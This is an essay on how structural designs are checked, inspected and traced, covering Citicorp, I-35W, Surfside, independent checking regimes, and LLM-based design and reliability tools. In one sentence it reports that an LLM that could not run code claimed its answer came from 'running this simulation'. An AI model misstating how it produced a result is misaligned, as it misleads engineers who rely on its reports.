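Workers welded reinforcement over the joints at night and stopped before office staff arrived. 99% Invisible reports that 2,500 Red Cross volunteers stood by and three weather services watched for storms. Hurricane Ella moved up the coast during the work but did not make landfall. The repairs cost $4.3 million, according to PBS's *Citicorp Headquarters*, and engineers then judged the tower able to withstand a storm that comes once in 700 years.

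The student knew whose office to call, and LeMessurier understood the design well enough to see why the question mattered. He also had the standing to persuade others to repair an occupied skyscraper. If an AI model had designed the braces and nobody at the firm had understood them well, the call might not have led to repairs. A newer model could recheck the design, but somebody would still have to ask it to, believe the result and act on it.

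It is still unclear how much danger the tower was in. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, calculated that if the tower was safe in head-on winds, it was also safe in corner winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. The repairs would then have been unnecessary. Duthinh reached a similar result in *Blown away*, using a public database of wind-tunnel tests. But after seeing the tower's own wind-tunnel data, he wrote in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that he now understood the basis for the repairs. He also explained that engineers in the 1970s had added the loads on two adjacent faces as if both were steady and rose and fell together, which is not the case. LeMessurier's decision may therefore have been reasonable even if he misjudged the danger.

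This took so long to examine partly because LeMessurier kept the evidence private. Engineers Ireland notes that he released neither the internal report nor the wind-tunnel tests, and did not try to change New York's building code. The building's occupants learned nothing at the time, and the public heard the story 17 years later. ENR, reviewing a later book by Michael Greenburg, found that the book takes away some, but not all, of the credit LeMessurier received.

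Citicorp is also only one case, and it is famous because it went well. An engineer also certified the plans for the I-35W bridge, but in forty years nobody seems to have asked the engineer's firm the right question about the bridge's gusset plates.

### Losing the judgment to review

LeMessurier could reopen the design because he had spent a career designing structures. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, worries that future reviewers won't have that experience. Engineers acquire judgment by working through calculations and details, then seeing what happens on site and over the structure's life. If software takes over the calculations and firms split the rest into small tasks, junior engineers will follow fewer problems from beginning to end. Firms will still produce acceptable drawings, so the loss won't be visible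 on any one project.

Slow feedback makes this worse, because a reviewer who has lost the ability to find errors could keep a clean record for 20 years, like the engineer in the earlier example who repeated one mistake. The problem is also delayed, because today's senior reviewers trained before LLMs could do this work. Review could work well for 20 years and then deteriorate as they retire.

Prevatt has no measurements of this decline, but others in the profession share the concern. *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering* (Wala, 2025) lists the erosion of judgment among the main risks of AI and calls professional judgment the primary safeguard. If both are true, AI gradually weakens the main safeguard against its own risks.

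One reply is that earlier tools raised the same concern. Senior engineers told Prevatt that AI is another tool, like the slide rule or finite element software. In 1990 NSPE's ethics board feared that computer-aided design would become a crutch, but still allowed engineers to seal drawings made with it. The profession adapted, but the precedent is less reassuring because finite element software also helped to spread transfer slabs.

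Engineers can also learn from other people's failures. CROSS-UK collects confidential safety reports, has experts review them and publishes them without names. This helps with slow feedback, since thousands of engineers can learn from one engineer's near miss. But IStructE's *What we’re learning from CROSS* reviews more than 1,000 reports over twenty years and finds the same causes recurring, including poor checking and gaps in competence.

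The most practical reply is to keep junior engineers doing some designs by hand, as IStructE suggests. They can learn much of what they need without waiting decades for errors to surface. A graduate can find out the same afternoon that they chose the wrong supports if a senior engineer goes through the work with them. But a firm that trains people this way gives up some of the savings from AI now, and its competitors may not.

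### What the reviewer has to find

Even with good training, the view depends on reviewers finding the errors that matter, and sometimes they do. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes a building control officer who noticed a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in design software. But the officer worked outside the design team, which had already submitted the work without noticing the error.

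Reviewers have most trouble with a calculation that is correct for the wrong structure, like the one for the office beam. To find that error, the reviewer has to compare the supports in the calculation with those in the drawings. Someone who has designed many such beams would probably check the supports first, but someone who has mostly read AI output may check the arithmetic, which is the part current models are least likely to get wrong.

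How often reviewers find errors and how readily they defer to AI therefore matter as much as how often AI makes errors. Suppose people make serious errors in 20 of every 100 designs and an experienced reviewer finds 16, so 4 flawed designs get built. If an AI model makes serious errors in only 5 of every 100, but a reviewer who rarely sees an error finds 1, contractors still build 4 flawed structures. The firm, however, records 1 correction instead of 16.

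## The view that independent calculation should verify every design

A reviewer who reads a calculation can miss an error that redoing it from the beginning would have revealed. Some engineers and regulators therefore want someone who had no part in the design to recalculate it before construction starts.

Proponents of independent calculation argue that most design errors stay hidden for decades only because nobody does the right calculation. Engineers know how a beam or a plate carries load, design codes specify how much it must carry, and a computer can compare the two in minutes. The gusset plates on the I-35W bridge failed after forty years, but investigators then needed less than six months to establish that they were too thin, and an independent engineer could have found this before construction.

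The argument for independent calculation applies equally to AI-generated designs, because a checker who recalculates a design doesn't have to trust the model that produced it or understand how the model reached its answer.

### Licensed checkers in Germany

German states write their own building codes. Bavaria sorts buildings into five classes, roughly from small houses to tall blocks. Every building in the top two classes needs an independent check of its stability proof, the set of calculations showing that the structure will stand up (*Art. 62a Standsicherheitsnachweis*).

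*Bautechnische Nachweise* (2024), from Bavaria's building ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr, sets out who checks the proof. For special buildings, such as high-rises, the building authority either checks it or appoints a licensed checking engineer or a public checking office. For other buildings that need a check, the owner hires a licensed expert and must file the expert's certificate when announcing the start of work. Houses in the two lowest classes need no check, and neither do single-storey buildings where nobody stays for long, if they cover at most 1,600 square metres and span at most 12 metres.

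Most other buildings in the lower classes, along with bridges, tanks and grandstands, need a check if they fail any of a list of criteria. Neumarkt's *Erläuterungen zum Kriterienkatalog* explains that one criterion is that the structure carries no exceptional or dynamic loads. The structural designer can fill in the list, so the designer's own answers may decide whether anyone else looks at the design. An engineer who hasn't noticed that a structure is unusual could mark every criterion as met.

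The checkers must be independent. They may not take a job that they or their staff have already worked on as designers, contractors or site managers. The owner may pay them but cannot give them instructions. A model ordinance from the Bauministerkonferenz, the conference of Germany's state building ministers, also excludes anyone with related interests in making, trading or supplying goods. *Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022) describes the checker as a trustee of the public administration.

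Checkers certify that the stability proof is complete and correct, according to BayernPortal, Bavaria's public services website. That goes further than an engineer's seal in Alabama, which is explicitly not a guarantee. The same checker then monitors construction to check that the builders follow the proof.

Bavaria also exempts designs that a checking office has already approved as a type. DIBt, a German technical authority for construction, offers this approval to anyone who plans to use one design in several places (*Structural design type approval*). Type approval saves a lot of repeated work, but an error that the single check misses goes into every copy.

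None of this proves that the system prevents failures. Schüßler-Plan's *Independent inspection of structures* credits it with finding deficiencies at the design stage, but the firm sells these checks and gives no figures. *Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017), by a checking engineer from the Dresden area, describes an intense debate in Europe about how far firms' internal inspections could replace outside checkers.

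### The strictest category for British bridges

Britain introduced certificates for the design and checking of road structures in the 1970s, after several bridges around the world had failed, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main roads, sets the current procedure. Its *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, puts each structure into one of four categories.

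| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spans under 5 metres | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 1 | Single spans of 5 to 20 metres | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 2 | Anything not in the other categories | A separate team, which may be in the same firm |
| 3 | Spans over 50 metres, novel designs, critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect | A separate organisation |

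The I-35W bridge had a main span of about 139 metres, so it would have been in category 3. Including parts that are hard to inspect makes sense, because a calculation may be the only realistic chance of finding a latent error in them.

The checking organisation must examine every aspect of the design. It builds its own analytical models and does its own calculations, and it must not exchange calculation sheets with the designer. The two may compare results as they go and may use different methods. The checker must also confirm that the designer has transferred the calculations correctly to the drawings and specification. This step covers errors that never appear in a structural model, such as a connection that is weaker on the drawing than in the calculation.

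However, the two organisations share a starting point. Before the detailed design, both sign an "approval in principle", which records the loading, standards and methods of analysis, and the checker then works to it. If this document leaves out a load, two separate teams can calculate correctly and still agree on an unsafe bridge. The checker must report anything in the document that needs changing, but can do so only if it notices the problem. The highway authority is unlikely to help at that stage, because it agrees the principles and does not review calculations.

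### A design loop with an outside verifier

Independent checking by people is slow and expensive, which is one reason why small structures escape it. Researchers are now trying to automate part of it. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, from August 2026, describes a system in which LLM agents propose a design and ordinary engineering software accepts it or sends it back. It works like this:

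1. A user describes the structure in words, and an LLM turns the description into dimensions, materials, supports and loads.
2. Software confirms that the model has joints, loads and at least one support, and shows the user a preview to approve.
3. A finite element program calculates the stresses and deflections.
4. A code checker compares them with fixed limits. A simply supported beam, for example, may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span.
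5. If the design breaks a limit, the LLM receives the actual value, the limit, the size of the excess and a direction for the repair, such as making the beam deeper. It revises the design, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4, up to ten times.
6. Once the design passes, the system scores its safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the LLM proposes three alternatives, the software analyses each one, and the system keeps the best.

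The researchers tested this on 44 cases, running each one ten times with the repair loop and ten times without it.

| Structure | Cases | Met the code without the loop | Met the code with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

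Adding agents made no difference by itself. With DeepSeek V4, a single prompt, one agent with tools and the full team of five agents all scored 56.8 per cent until the researchers connected the loop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 15 runs on a small subset passed, but that is too few runs to show that the choice of model doesn't matter.

About six of the 440 runs with the loop failed, all of them on frames. The loop can resize beams and columns but cannot rearrange them, so it could not fix a poor layout. In those runs the system listed the remaining violations and marked the design as failed, leaving the decision to an engineer. A reported failure is much safer than a file that runs normally but contains the wrong structure.

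The software, though, analyses whatever supports and loads the LLM has written down, and the main protection against a misreading is the preview that the user approves. In the tests, scripts gave default replies in place of a user, so the score of 98.6 per cent does not measure how often people would catch a wrong support. The structures tested were all flat and simple. The limits the paper lists cover deflection, stress and the slenderness of truss members, but not connections.

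The loop also reduced the material used by 5.8 per cent, and the lowest safety factor in each design fell from an average of about 10.4 to 6.7. The code didn't require the extra material, but it would have helped protect the structure against mistakes that the software couldn't detect. A factor of 6.7 still leaves plenty of room, but a system that trimmed every part to the limit would leave only the code's own safety margin.

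### Calculating the chance of failure

A code check shows whether a part meets the code, while a reliability analysis estimates the probability that the part will fail. Few engineers have the training to do a reliability analysis. In July 2026, Jeon, Lee and colleagues automated this kind of analysis in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*.

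In one of their examples, a steel column buckles if the load on it exceeds its buckling capacity. The margin is

g = π²EI / L² − P

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the column's cross-section, L is its length and P is the load. The user supplies an average, a spread and a type of probability curve for each quantity. One LLM agent turns this into a structured problem, another picks a method, and a third writes code that calls a tested solver. The solver, which is ordinary software, calculates the probability that g is zero or less. A final agent explains the result. For this column the answer was a reliability index (β) of 2.66, or about 1 chance in 258 of failure, well short of the Eurocode target of 3.8.

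The system produced an answer for all 20 test problems. Its median error in the failure probability was 3.8 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent when the researchers directly asked the LLM behind most of the agents. That LLM could not run code, but its answer for the column referred to the results of "running this simulation". It also underestimated the probability of one rare failure by a factor of more than 10,000. The models were small open-weight ones from Google's Gemma 4 family, and a leading model would probably do better.

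The system's worst error was on a bridge girder. It put the chance of failure at 0.12 per cent, when the reference answer was 2.3 per cent, about 19 times higher. The solver worked properly, but the agent that picks the method chose a fast approximation unsuited to this girder. The approximation treats the boundary between safe and failed combinations of load and strength as straight, and here the boundary was strongly curved. A slower method, which draws random loads and strengths many times and counts the failures, would have avoided this error. The system offers the user a more refined calculation afterwards, but Jeon and colleagues did not test whether that would have corrected the figure.

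Even a perfect solver depends on the curves that the user supplies. The column can carry about 1,827 kilonewtons on average, with a spread of about 132, and the load averages 1,000 with a spread of 200. The user described the load with a Gumbel curve, which allows for occasional very high values. With a bell curve that has the same average and spread, the simple formula for β gives

β = (1,827 − 1,000) / √(132² + 200²) ≈ 3.45

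or about 1 chance in 3,600. So the choice of curve alone changes the answer about fourteenfold. The two curves look similar for ordinary loads and differ mainly in the rare ones, where engineers have the least data.

The method also can't yet check a whole design. It handles one part and one kind of failure at a time, and it doesn't yet connect to finite element models.

### Meeting a code and being safe

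A design passes a check when a model of the structure satisfies written rules. The structure can still be unsafe if the model doesn't match it or the rules don't cover the case.

The office beam described earlier has the first problem. A code checker given that model, with its wrong supports, would pass the beam every time, however accurate the software was. Transfer slabs have the second problem, since they can pass the usual punching check even when the columns stand too close together for it to apply. A check can also leave a part out, as Minnesota's load ratings left out the gusset plates.

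Codes don't claim to cover such errors. The Eurocode target of about 7 failures in 100,000 over 50 years assumes a correct design. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 design in 100 contains an undetected error that removes a quarter of the capacity. As calculated earlier, such a structure has a 1.6 per cent chance of failing in 50 years. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 0.00007 + 0.01 × 0.016 ≈ 0.00023

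or 23 in 100,000, more than three times the target. If an independent check caught nine in ten of these errors, the figure would fall to about 9 in 100,000. That is a large benefit for the price of a second calculation. But errors that the check cannot detect would stay in the designs at the same rate as before, and after a few years of checking they would make up most of what was left.

### How defenders reply

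Defenders of verification accept most of this, and answer that the checker should do more than rerun the designer's file.

The easiest check to add is a simple model worked out by hand. For a beam under an even load, the moment in the middle plus the average of the moments at the two ends always equals wL²/8, whatever the supports are. For the office beam that total is 240 kNm. The designer's model has 80 kNm in the middle and 160 kNm at each end, which gives the correct total. But the end connections would have to resist 160 kNm, and the drawings show simple bolts that cannot, so the middle of the beam has to resist all 240 kNm. This check takes a minute and needs no software, but it depends on someone thinking to look at the connections, and it works less well for a complicated floor where the load can take several paths.

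A second model is more thorough, provided the checker builds it from the drawings. A checker who starts from the designer's analysis file inherits its supports, while one working from the drawings would see the bolted connections and probably model them as pins. The results would then differ from the designer's, and the engineers would have to find out why.

AI could make second models much quicker to build. The August system took about two minutes per design. But in the tests by Qin and colleagues, AI models working from images or drawing files got the structure right only about half the time. A wrong second model is less dangerous than a wrong design, since it usually causes a false alarm. But if nearly half of all checks produced false alarms, engineers would soon stop investigating them. Both models could also contain the same mistake, and how likely that is depends on how similar the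 two checkers are.

Neither of these additions helps much when the rules themselves are wrong for the case, but physical tests can. A laboratory can load a new type of connection until it breaks and compare the result with the code's prediction. Similarly, when outside parties propose temporary works with little or no track record, National Highways recommends trying them first on a test site or a minor road. Such tests are slow and costly, and a short one cannot reproduce fifty years of rust or the worst storm in a century. They make most sense for details that designers will repeat many times.

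The remaining reply is to stop designers from using a code beyond its limits. On British roads, a design that departs from the standards needs specific approval, with reasons, and usually moves up to at least category 2, while novel designs go to category 3. Automated verifiers could have similar limits. The August system already checks whether it supports a type of structure before analysing it, and a stricter version could refuse any layout outside the range for which engineers have tested the code's formulas.

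Someone would still have to define that range. For transfer slabs, the profession took about 25 years to publish a rule requiring a different method for closely spaced columns. A verifier programmed in 2010 with the code's ordinary punching check could have passed the same slabs that engineers were passing by hand.

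## The view that structures should be inspected and traced after construction

A flawed design can pass every check before construction because the published rule is wrong, or because the designer and checker relied on the same mistaken assumption, and the contractor then builds the error into the structure. Supporters of inspection after construction therefore argue that oversight has to continue for as long as people use the structure.

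Their best argument is that engineers keep learning while the building stays as it is. Someone who examines a transfer slab today can use a method for closely spaced columns that was published after most of these slabs were built. The argument is stronger with AI. A model that helps design a building in 2027 will probably be out of use within a few years, but its successors can recheck the work.

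The later engineers find a design error, the less risk they can remove by repairing it. If the risk is spread evenly over 50 years, a repair in year 10 removes four-fifths of it, a repair in year 30 removes two-fifths, and a repair in year 40 removes one-fifth.

### What the law requires

US bridges have the strictest inspection regime of those compared here. *Inspection procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an inspection within three months of a new bridge's opening. After that, the default interval is 24 months, or 60 for underwater parts (US Army Corps of Engineers [USACE], 2026). The 2022 revision of the rules lets states extend the routine interval to 48 months for bridges that meet certain criteria (Federal Register, 2022). Steel members in tension whose failure could bring down the bridge need hands-on inspections, the first within 12 months.

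The same rules require a load rating. Engineers must complete it within three months of the first inspection and redo it when the bridge's condition or loads change significantly. If the rating is too low for legal traffic, the state must post a weight limit within 30 days, and it must close any bridge that can't carry three tons. The rating calculation is more likely to expose a design error than visual inspection, however thorough, but on I-35W it left out the parts that had been designed incorrectly.

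Florida's rules for buildings applied much later in a structure's life. From 1975, Miami-Dade County required most buildings other than houses and duplexes to be recertified as structurally safe at 40 years and every 10 years after that. Miami-Dade County's *Miami Dade County Building Recertification for Building Owners* (2022) describes the purpose as getting "a set of trained eyes" to see how a building is ageing. The Miami Herald (2022) reported that Champlain Towers South, a seafront block of flats in Surfside, was undergoing repairs related to its 40-year recertification when part of it collapsed on 24 June 2021. The collapse killed 98 people.

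A year later the county cut the first deadline from 40 years to 30, according to Miami-Dade County's *Existing Building Inspection Workgroup MDC Presentation*. Florida also passed a statewide law for residential condominium and cooperative buildings of three or more storeys. The current version, *Mandatory structural inspections for condominium and cooperative buildings* in the Florida Statutes (2026), sets the first inspection at 30 years, or at 25 where the local authority decides that conditions such as salt water justify it.

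The inspection has two phases. In the first, a licensed architect or engineer looks over the building. The law requires the second phase, which can include testing, only if the first reveals "substantial structural deterioration". Cracks and sagging count only if the inspector judges them to be signs of such deterioration. Under the law, the inspection is not meant to determine whether the building complies with the building code. An inspector who sees no deterioration can therefore finish without opening the original calculations.

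In England, the Building Safety Act 2022 requires the people responsible for higher-risk buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, to assess the risk of structural failure at regular intervals and whenever they have reason to doubt the last assessment. The Act sets no age for a first structural inspection. The people responsible must also prepare a safety case, which gives them a reason to look for the drawings. Rushton, a chartered surveyor, recommends starting with the drawings when looking for transfer slabs. On the drawings, columns that do not line up from floor to floor, or one unusually thick floor, can reveal a slab that ceilings and cladding hide from an inspector.

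| Regime | Timing | Method | When engineers recalculate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bridges | Within 3 months of opening, then usually every 24 months | Visual, with hands-on inspection of critical steel members | Within 3 months of the first inspection, and after significant changes |
| Miami-Dade buildings before 2022 | At 40 years, then every 10 | Inspection for signs of distress | If the inspecting engineer sees a need |
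| Florida condominiums now | At 30 years (25 in some places), then every 10 | Visual, with a second phase if there is substantial deterioration | If the inspecting engineer sees a need |
| Higher-risk buildings in England | Regular risk assessments, with no fixed interval | Documents first, then inspection where needed | If the assessment raises doubts about the structure |

Engineers working on a safety case for Royal Gateway, the London blocks evacuated this autumn, became suspicious when they looked at the drawings. The Florida law would not have required an inspection of a building of that kind until it was at least 25 years old.

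### What was wrong at Surfside

NIST (2026) published its technical findings on the collapse in June, after nearly five years of work. It traced the start of the collapse to the pool deck, a concrete slab at street level resting on columns in the garage below. The slab failed by punching shear, the same brittle failure that British engineers worry about in transfer slabs. When the deck fell, it damaged two joints at the foot of the tower, and most of the tower collapsed.

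NIST hired a structural design firm to check the original design against the codes of its day. The firm found that the pool deck and part of the neighbouring parking deck were too weak in many places, both in bending and where the slabs met the columns. At some locations, the design provided less than half the strength the code required.

The contractor then further weakened the deck. The upper layer of reinforcing bars should have been three-quarters of an inch below the surface but was generally about 2 inches down. In a slab 10 inches thick, that would reduce the depth over which the bars work by about 14 per cent, and the bending strength by roughly the same proportion. At one column, only two bars passed over the top in each direction, although the drawings called for four. According to NIST, the faults in design and construction account for most of the missing safety margin, so the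 deck was dangerously weak before anyone moved in.

Later changes used up the remaining safety margin. The deck carried planters that the drawings did not show. Fifteen years after construction, the owners' association refurbished the deck because of cracks, leaks and signs of rust. The work added sand and new paving, which put more weight on a slab that was already too weak. NIST thinks further corrosion probably brought the deck to the point of failure. In its news release, NIST (2026) also ruled out several other possible causes, including sinkholes, storm damage, vibration from nearby construction and the roof repairs under way at the time.

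These findings rest on unusually strong physical evidence. A university laboratory built eight full-scale copies of the connections between slab and column, using stone from what investigators believe was the original source. Researchers rusted the bars in some of them with salt water and electric current, then loaded all eight until they broke. Explaining the collapse required these tests, but finding the design error mainly required the drawings and the old codes, so an engineer could have checked for it at any time in the building's 40 years.

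Under the American bridge rule, extra permanent weight can trigger a new load rating. If Florida had applied that rule to buildings, the new paving could have triggered one in the mid-1990s, 25 years before the collapse.

An earlier inspection for wear would probably have helped much less. Dawn Lehman, an engineering professor whom the Miami Herald hired to investigate the collapse, said many of the changes to the county's recertification guidelines did not reflect what went wrong at Surfside. A county grand jury had suggested a first inspection at 10 to 15 years, and a state engineering association had suggested 20 years for coastal buildings. Either schedule would have brought more inspectors to the building sooner, but they would have been checking for wear in a deck whose main fault was in its design.

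### How much inspectors find

Inspectors have trouble even with the damage that visual inspection is meant to detect. In the first thorough test in the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 bridge inspectors from 25 state agencies inspected the same seven bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of each main part from 0 to 9, and a single part received between four and five different ratings on average. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, so parts in poor condition tended to get better ratings than they deserved.

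The in-depth inspections went worse. On one bridge, inspectors made more than 300 examinations of details with small signs of cracking in the welds, and correctly identified the signs in 12 of them. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 finds. On another bridge, FHWA had planted a crack indication in a small weld, and 3 of 42 inspectors reported it. Inspectors missed these signs partly because about 40 per cent of them gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

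A less prominent FHWA finding is more relevant to design errors. When researchers asked inspectors about the bridges they were examining, on average fewer than a quarter correctly described the supports. The office beam in the earlier example was unsafe because its real supports differed from those in the calculation, and an inspector who does not register what the supports are cannot notice such a difference.

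Purdue University ran a more controlled trial, reported in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019). The team built a frame that imitated a two-span bridge, with its steel about 25 feet above the ground, and hung 147 painted test pieces on it. The pieces had 70 cracks, from half an inch to just over 5 inches long. Most were real fatigue cracks grown by repeated loading, and the rest were fine cuts at rivet holes. Thirty inspectors examined the pieces from a lift, one at a time, and took about four hours each.

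On average the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65 per cent. The best found 60 and the worst 22. Each inspector also reported an average of 90 cracks that did not exist, and those who raised more false alarms did not find more cracks. Inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crack 1 inch long and a 90 per cent chance of detecting one 5½ inches long.

| Inspection | Inspectors | Cracks found on average |
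|---|---|---|
| Painted steel, close up | 30 | 65% |
| Weathering steel, close up | 11 | 11% |
| All steel, from the ground | 11 | 4% |

The two lower figures somewhat understate the inspectors' ability. Rust gradually covered the cracks in the weathering steel, whereas traffic on a real bridge would have kept them open, and some cracks could not be seen from the ground. Campbell and colleagues stopped both tests early. Even so, inspectors carry out many routine inspections from the ground, and the trial suggests that they can judge little from there beyond a bridge's general condition.

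Experience did not improve detection, which fell very slightly with years in the job. Many inspectors told the team that they had seen few real fatigue cracks in their careers. Feedback is slow here too, and inspectors rarely learn which cracks they missed, so they get little chance to improve. Campbell and colleagues recommended a practical test with known cracks before anyone qualifies, which would show inspectors their results the same day.

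Cameras and AI may eventually inspect structures better than people do, but few developers have measured their performance in the same way. *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges* notes that no one had established how detection depended on crack size for several existing automatic systems, and calculates that relationship for one neural network. Even an automatic system that found every crack would be looking only for damage. A plate half as thick as it should be would look fine in every photograph if it had no cracks and its paint was good.

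### What can reveal a design error in a finished structure

To find a design error, engineers have to compare the structure with what it should have been. They can do this by recalculating its capacity, loading it and measuring how it responds, or leaving sensors on it.

Recalculation is the most direct method, and it worked at both Royal Gateway and Surfside, though at Surfside only after the collapse. It has two main weaknesses. An engineer who uses the same rule as the designer will repeat the designer's mistake, so rechecking a transfer slab with the ordinary punching check is of little use. The drawings also may not match the building. Recalculating the Surfside deck perfectly from its drawings would have exposed the weak design but not the misplaced bars.

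For older buildings, the engineer may also lack information about how the structure was built. Rushton explains that engineers can scan a slab to estimate its depth and sometimes the layout of its bars, but that it is hard to confirm whether the slab has the reinforcement that resists punching. Cutting into the concrete near a column to check is also risky. Records of how the contractor propped the slab during construction, which affects the forces in it, are often missing. Some assessments of these slabs are inconclusive.

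Engineers can do a load test without drawings. They put a known weight on the structure and measure how far it moves, which works very well for detecting a wrong support. The designer of the office beam described earlier calculated it with fixed ends, but the contractor built it with pinned ones. If engineers add 4 kN per metre, an ordinary amount of people and furniture, a typical steel beam of that strength should sag by about 3 millimetres with fixed ends and about 16 with pinned ends. The difference is too large to be instrument error, and the test is safe because the total moment stays well below what the beam can resist.

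Measuring how far a structure moves under everyday loads reveals only errors that affect stiffness. That movement depends mostly on the stiffness of the main members, which many dangerous errors barely change. Halving the thickness of a gusset plate has almost no effect on how much a bridge sags under a truck. The University of Minnesota's truck tests on I-35W, for example, did not reveal that the bridge's gusset plates were too thin.

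The alternative is a proof test, in which engineers load the structure heavily to see whether it survives. The load has to be very large to reveal a design error. In the earlier column example, the heaviest load in 50 years averages 100 units, a sound column can carry 193 on average, and one with the error can carry about 145. If engineers tested at 100, a load the column might meet only once in its life, about 999 in 1,000 flawed columns would pass. To break half of the flawed columns, engineers would have to load them to 145, which would also break about 1 in 150 sound ones. That risk may be acceptable for samples in a laboratory, but not for columns holding up an occupied building.

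Sensors can stay in place for years and catch changes between inspections. The Surfside collapse is a good argument for using them. The first connection failed about three weeks before the collapse and the second about one week before. NIST estimates that the slab around them dropped by an inch or two, but the surrounding deck temporarily held it up. People noticed a crack in a planter wall, a gate that jammed because one side had sunk, and water pouring down a garage column. An inspector who visits every two years has about a 3 per cent chance of visiting in any given three-week period, and one who visits every ten years has about 0.6 per cent. A sensor on the slab could have raised an alarm on the first day, but this would have helped only if somebody was responsible for acting on it.

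The baseline that engineers compare the readings with matters as much as the sensors. If they compare measured movement with the movement the design predicts, a wrong support shows up in the first week. They can instead treat the first year's readings as normal and look only for changes. This is simpler because it needs no structural model, but any error in the original design becomes part of the baseline, and the system reports no problem until something breaks.

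Neither method is reliable for brittle failure. A steel beam that is too weak in bending will usually sag visibly before it gives way, but a slab that is too weak in punching can behave almost exactly as predicted until a connection breaks. The Surfside deck showed warning signs three weeks before it collapsed only because neighbouring connections could carry the extra load for a while. Where neighbouring connections can't do this, the first unusual reading may come seconds before the collapse. There are sometimes earlier signs. At Wotton Court, a 12-storey English block that Rushton describes, a tribunal took cracks around key columns as evidence of probable punching shear, and they were serious enough for an emergency evacuation. But finishes hide the concrete in many buildings, and a surveyor may mistake such cracks for ordinary shrinkage. For brittle parts, recalculation is the only one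 of these methods that can reliably warn of failure years ahead, and only if the engineer has the right rule and knows what the contractor built.

Recalculating every structure would be expensive, so it makes sense to recalculate one when there is a reason, such as a change of load, a new code rule or news of a similar error elsewhere. Engineers can act on such news only if they hear about each other's mistakes.

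### Confidential reporting

Engineers have good reasons to keep quiet about errors. A firm that admits to one may face a claim, and an employee who reports a colleague may lose their job. CROSS, the British reporting scheme, addresses this by removing anything that could identify the people or the project before publishing a report.

Livesey, the scheme's manager, presents several of these cases in *Safety Report Examples*. In one, a masonry wall stood on a concrete transfer slab, but the designer's computer model treated the wall as concrete. A reinforced concrete wall can span between supports like a very deep beam, carrying much of its own weight and relieving the slab below. Masonry is too weak in tension to be relied on for this, so the slab has to carry the wall. The slab was built with half the reinforcement it needed and later required a steel beam to support it.

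Like the office beam error, this was a correct calculation for the wrong structure, and a person made it with ordinary software. In another of Livesey's cases, which is closer still to the office beam, a designer modelled a brick retaining wall as a panel held rigidly along three sides. But the design put movement joints every 4.5 metres, exactly where the model assumed the wall was fixed. The designer also assumed that compacted fill under the foundation could bear 800 kN per square metre, far more than engineers would normally allow.

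In a third case, CROSS learned of the same error in multiple units. The designer had hung balconies from bolts set in brickwork only 100 millimetres wide and had ignored the force pulling on the bolts. One report can lead other engineers to check their own balconies, and CROSS's *Punching shear assessments of flat slabs supporting out of line columns* (2025) serves a similar purpose for transfer slabs.

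Confidentiality makes people willing to report, but it also means that readers learn a type of error exists without learning which buildings have it. If an engineer told CROSS in 2032 that a certain AI model had been misreading supports, other engineers would know to look out for the error, but the owners of the affected buildings would not know that the warning concerned them. The scheme could help a lot by publishing the model's name and version, which it could do without identifying any building, but firms would still need records of where they had used the model.

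### What a recall would need

Carmakers can recall a faulty part because they know which cars contain it. Nobody can yet do the same for a faulty calculation. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to track projects where an AI tool's errors may have gone unnoticed, but for that to work decades later, the record would have to contain at least:

- the exact version of the AI model, the date, and the software and instructions that the firm used with it
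- the inputs, including the brief, the drawings, the loads and the supports
- the model's original output
- every change that an engineer made to the output, with the reason
- a permanent identifier for the structure, and a list of the parts that the AI model designed.

To know what a model produced in 2027, a firm has to keep the output as well as the model version and the inputs. Running the model again later is unlikely to work. The developer may have withdrawn it, and even an available model may give a different answer, as Qin and colleagues found when AI models repeated the same tasks.

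A hypothetical case shows why this detail is worth storing. Suppose that in 2040 researchers discover that one model version tended to treat simple bolted connections as fixed, and that a large firm used that version on 2,000 buildings. From the stored inputs, the firm finds that 300 of them have steel beams with bolted ends. From the record of changes, it finds that engineers corrected the supports in 180 of those, which leaves 120 to recalculate. A firm that had recorded only which projects used AI would have to investigate all 2,000, and a firm with no records would first have to ask retired staff which projects those were.

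A recall also needs somebody who can connect the fault to the buildings. The model's developer may learn about the fault but does not know where engineers used the model. The owner knows the building but probably not the model. The design firm knows both, and it may have closed. So the record has to stay with the building, and there has to be some way of searching many buildings at once. (Who then pays for the repairs is a separate question.)

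England already requires part of this for higher-risk buildings, under what the government calls the "golden thread". During design and construction, the client must keep a digital record of the information that shows the building is safe, and log significant changes. On completion, the record passes to the people who manage the building, who must keep it accurate and up to date. AI records would fit naturally in it. The change log is already similar to a record of overrides, although it covers changes to the approved design and not an engineer's corrections to a draft.

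The golden thread falls short of a recall system. It does not specifically require a record of the version of the software or AI model behind a calculation. It leaves out bridges, most offices and all the smaller blocks, which are also the structures least likely to have had an independent check. For older buildings, managers can record only what they can find. Each building has its own record, so a regulator trying to find every block designed with a particular AI model would have to ask the managers one by one. The regulator had much the same difficulty with transfer slabs.

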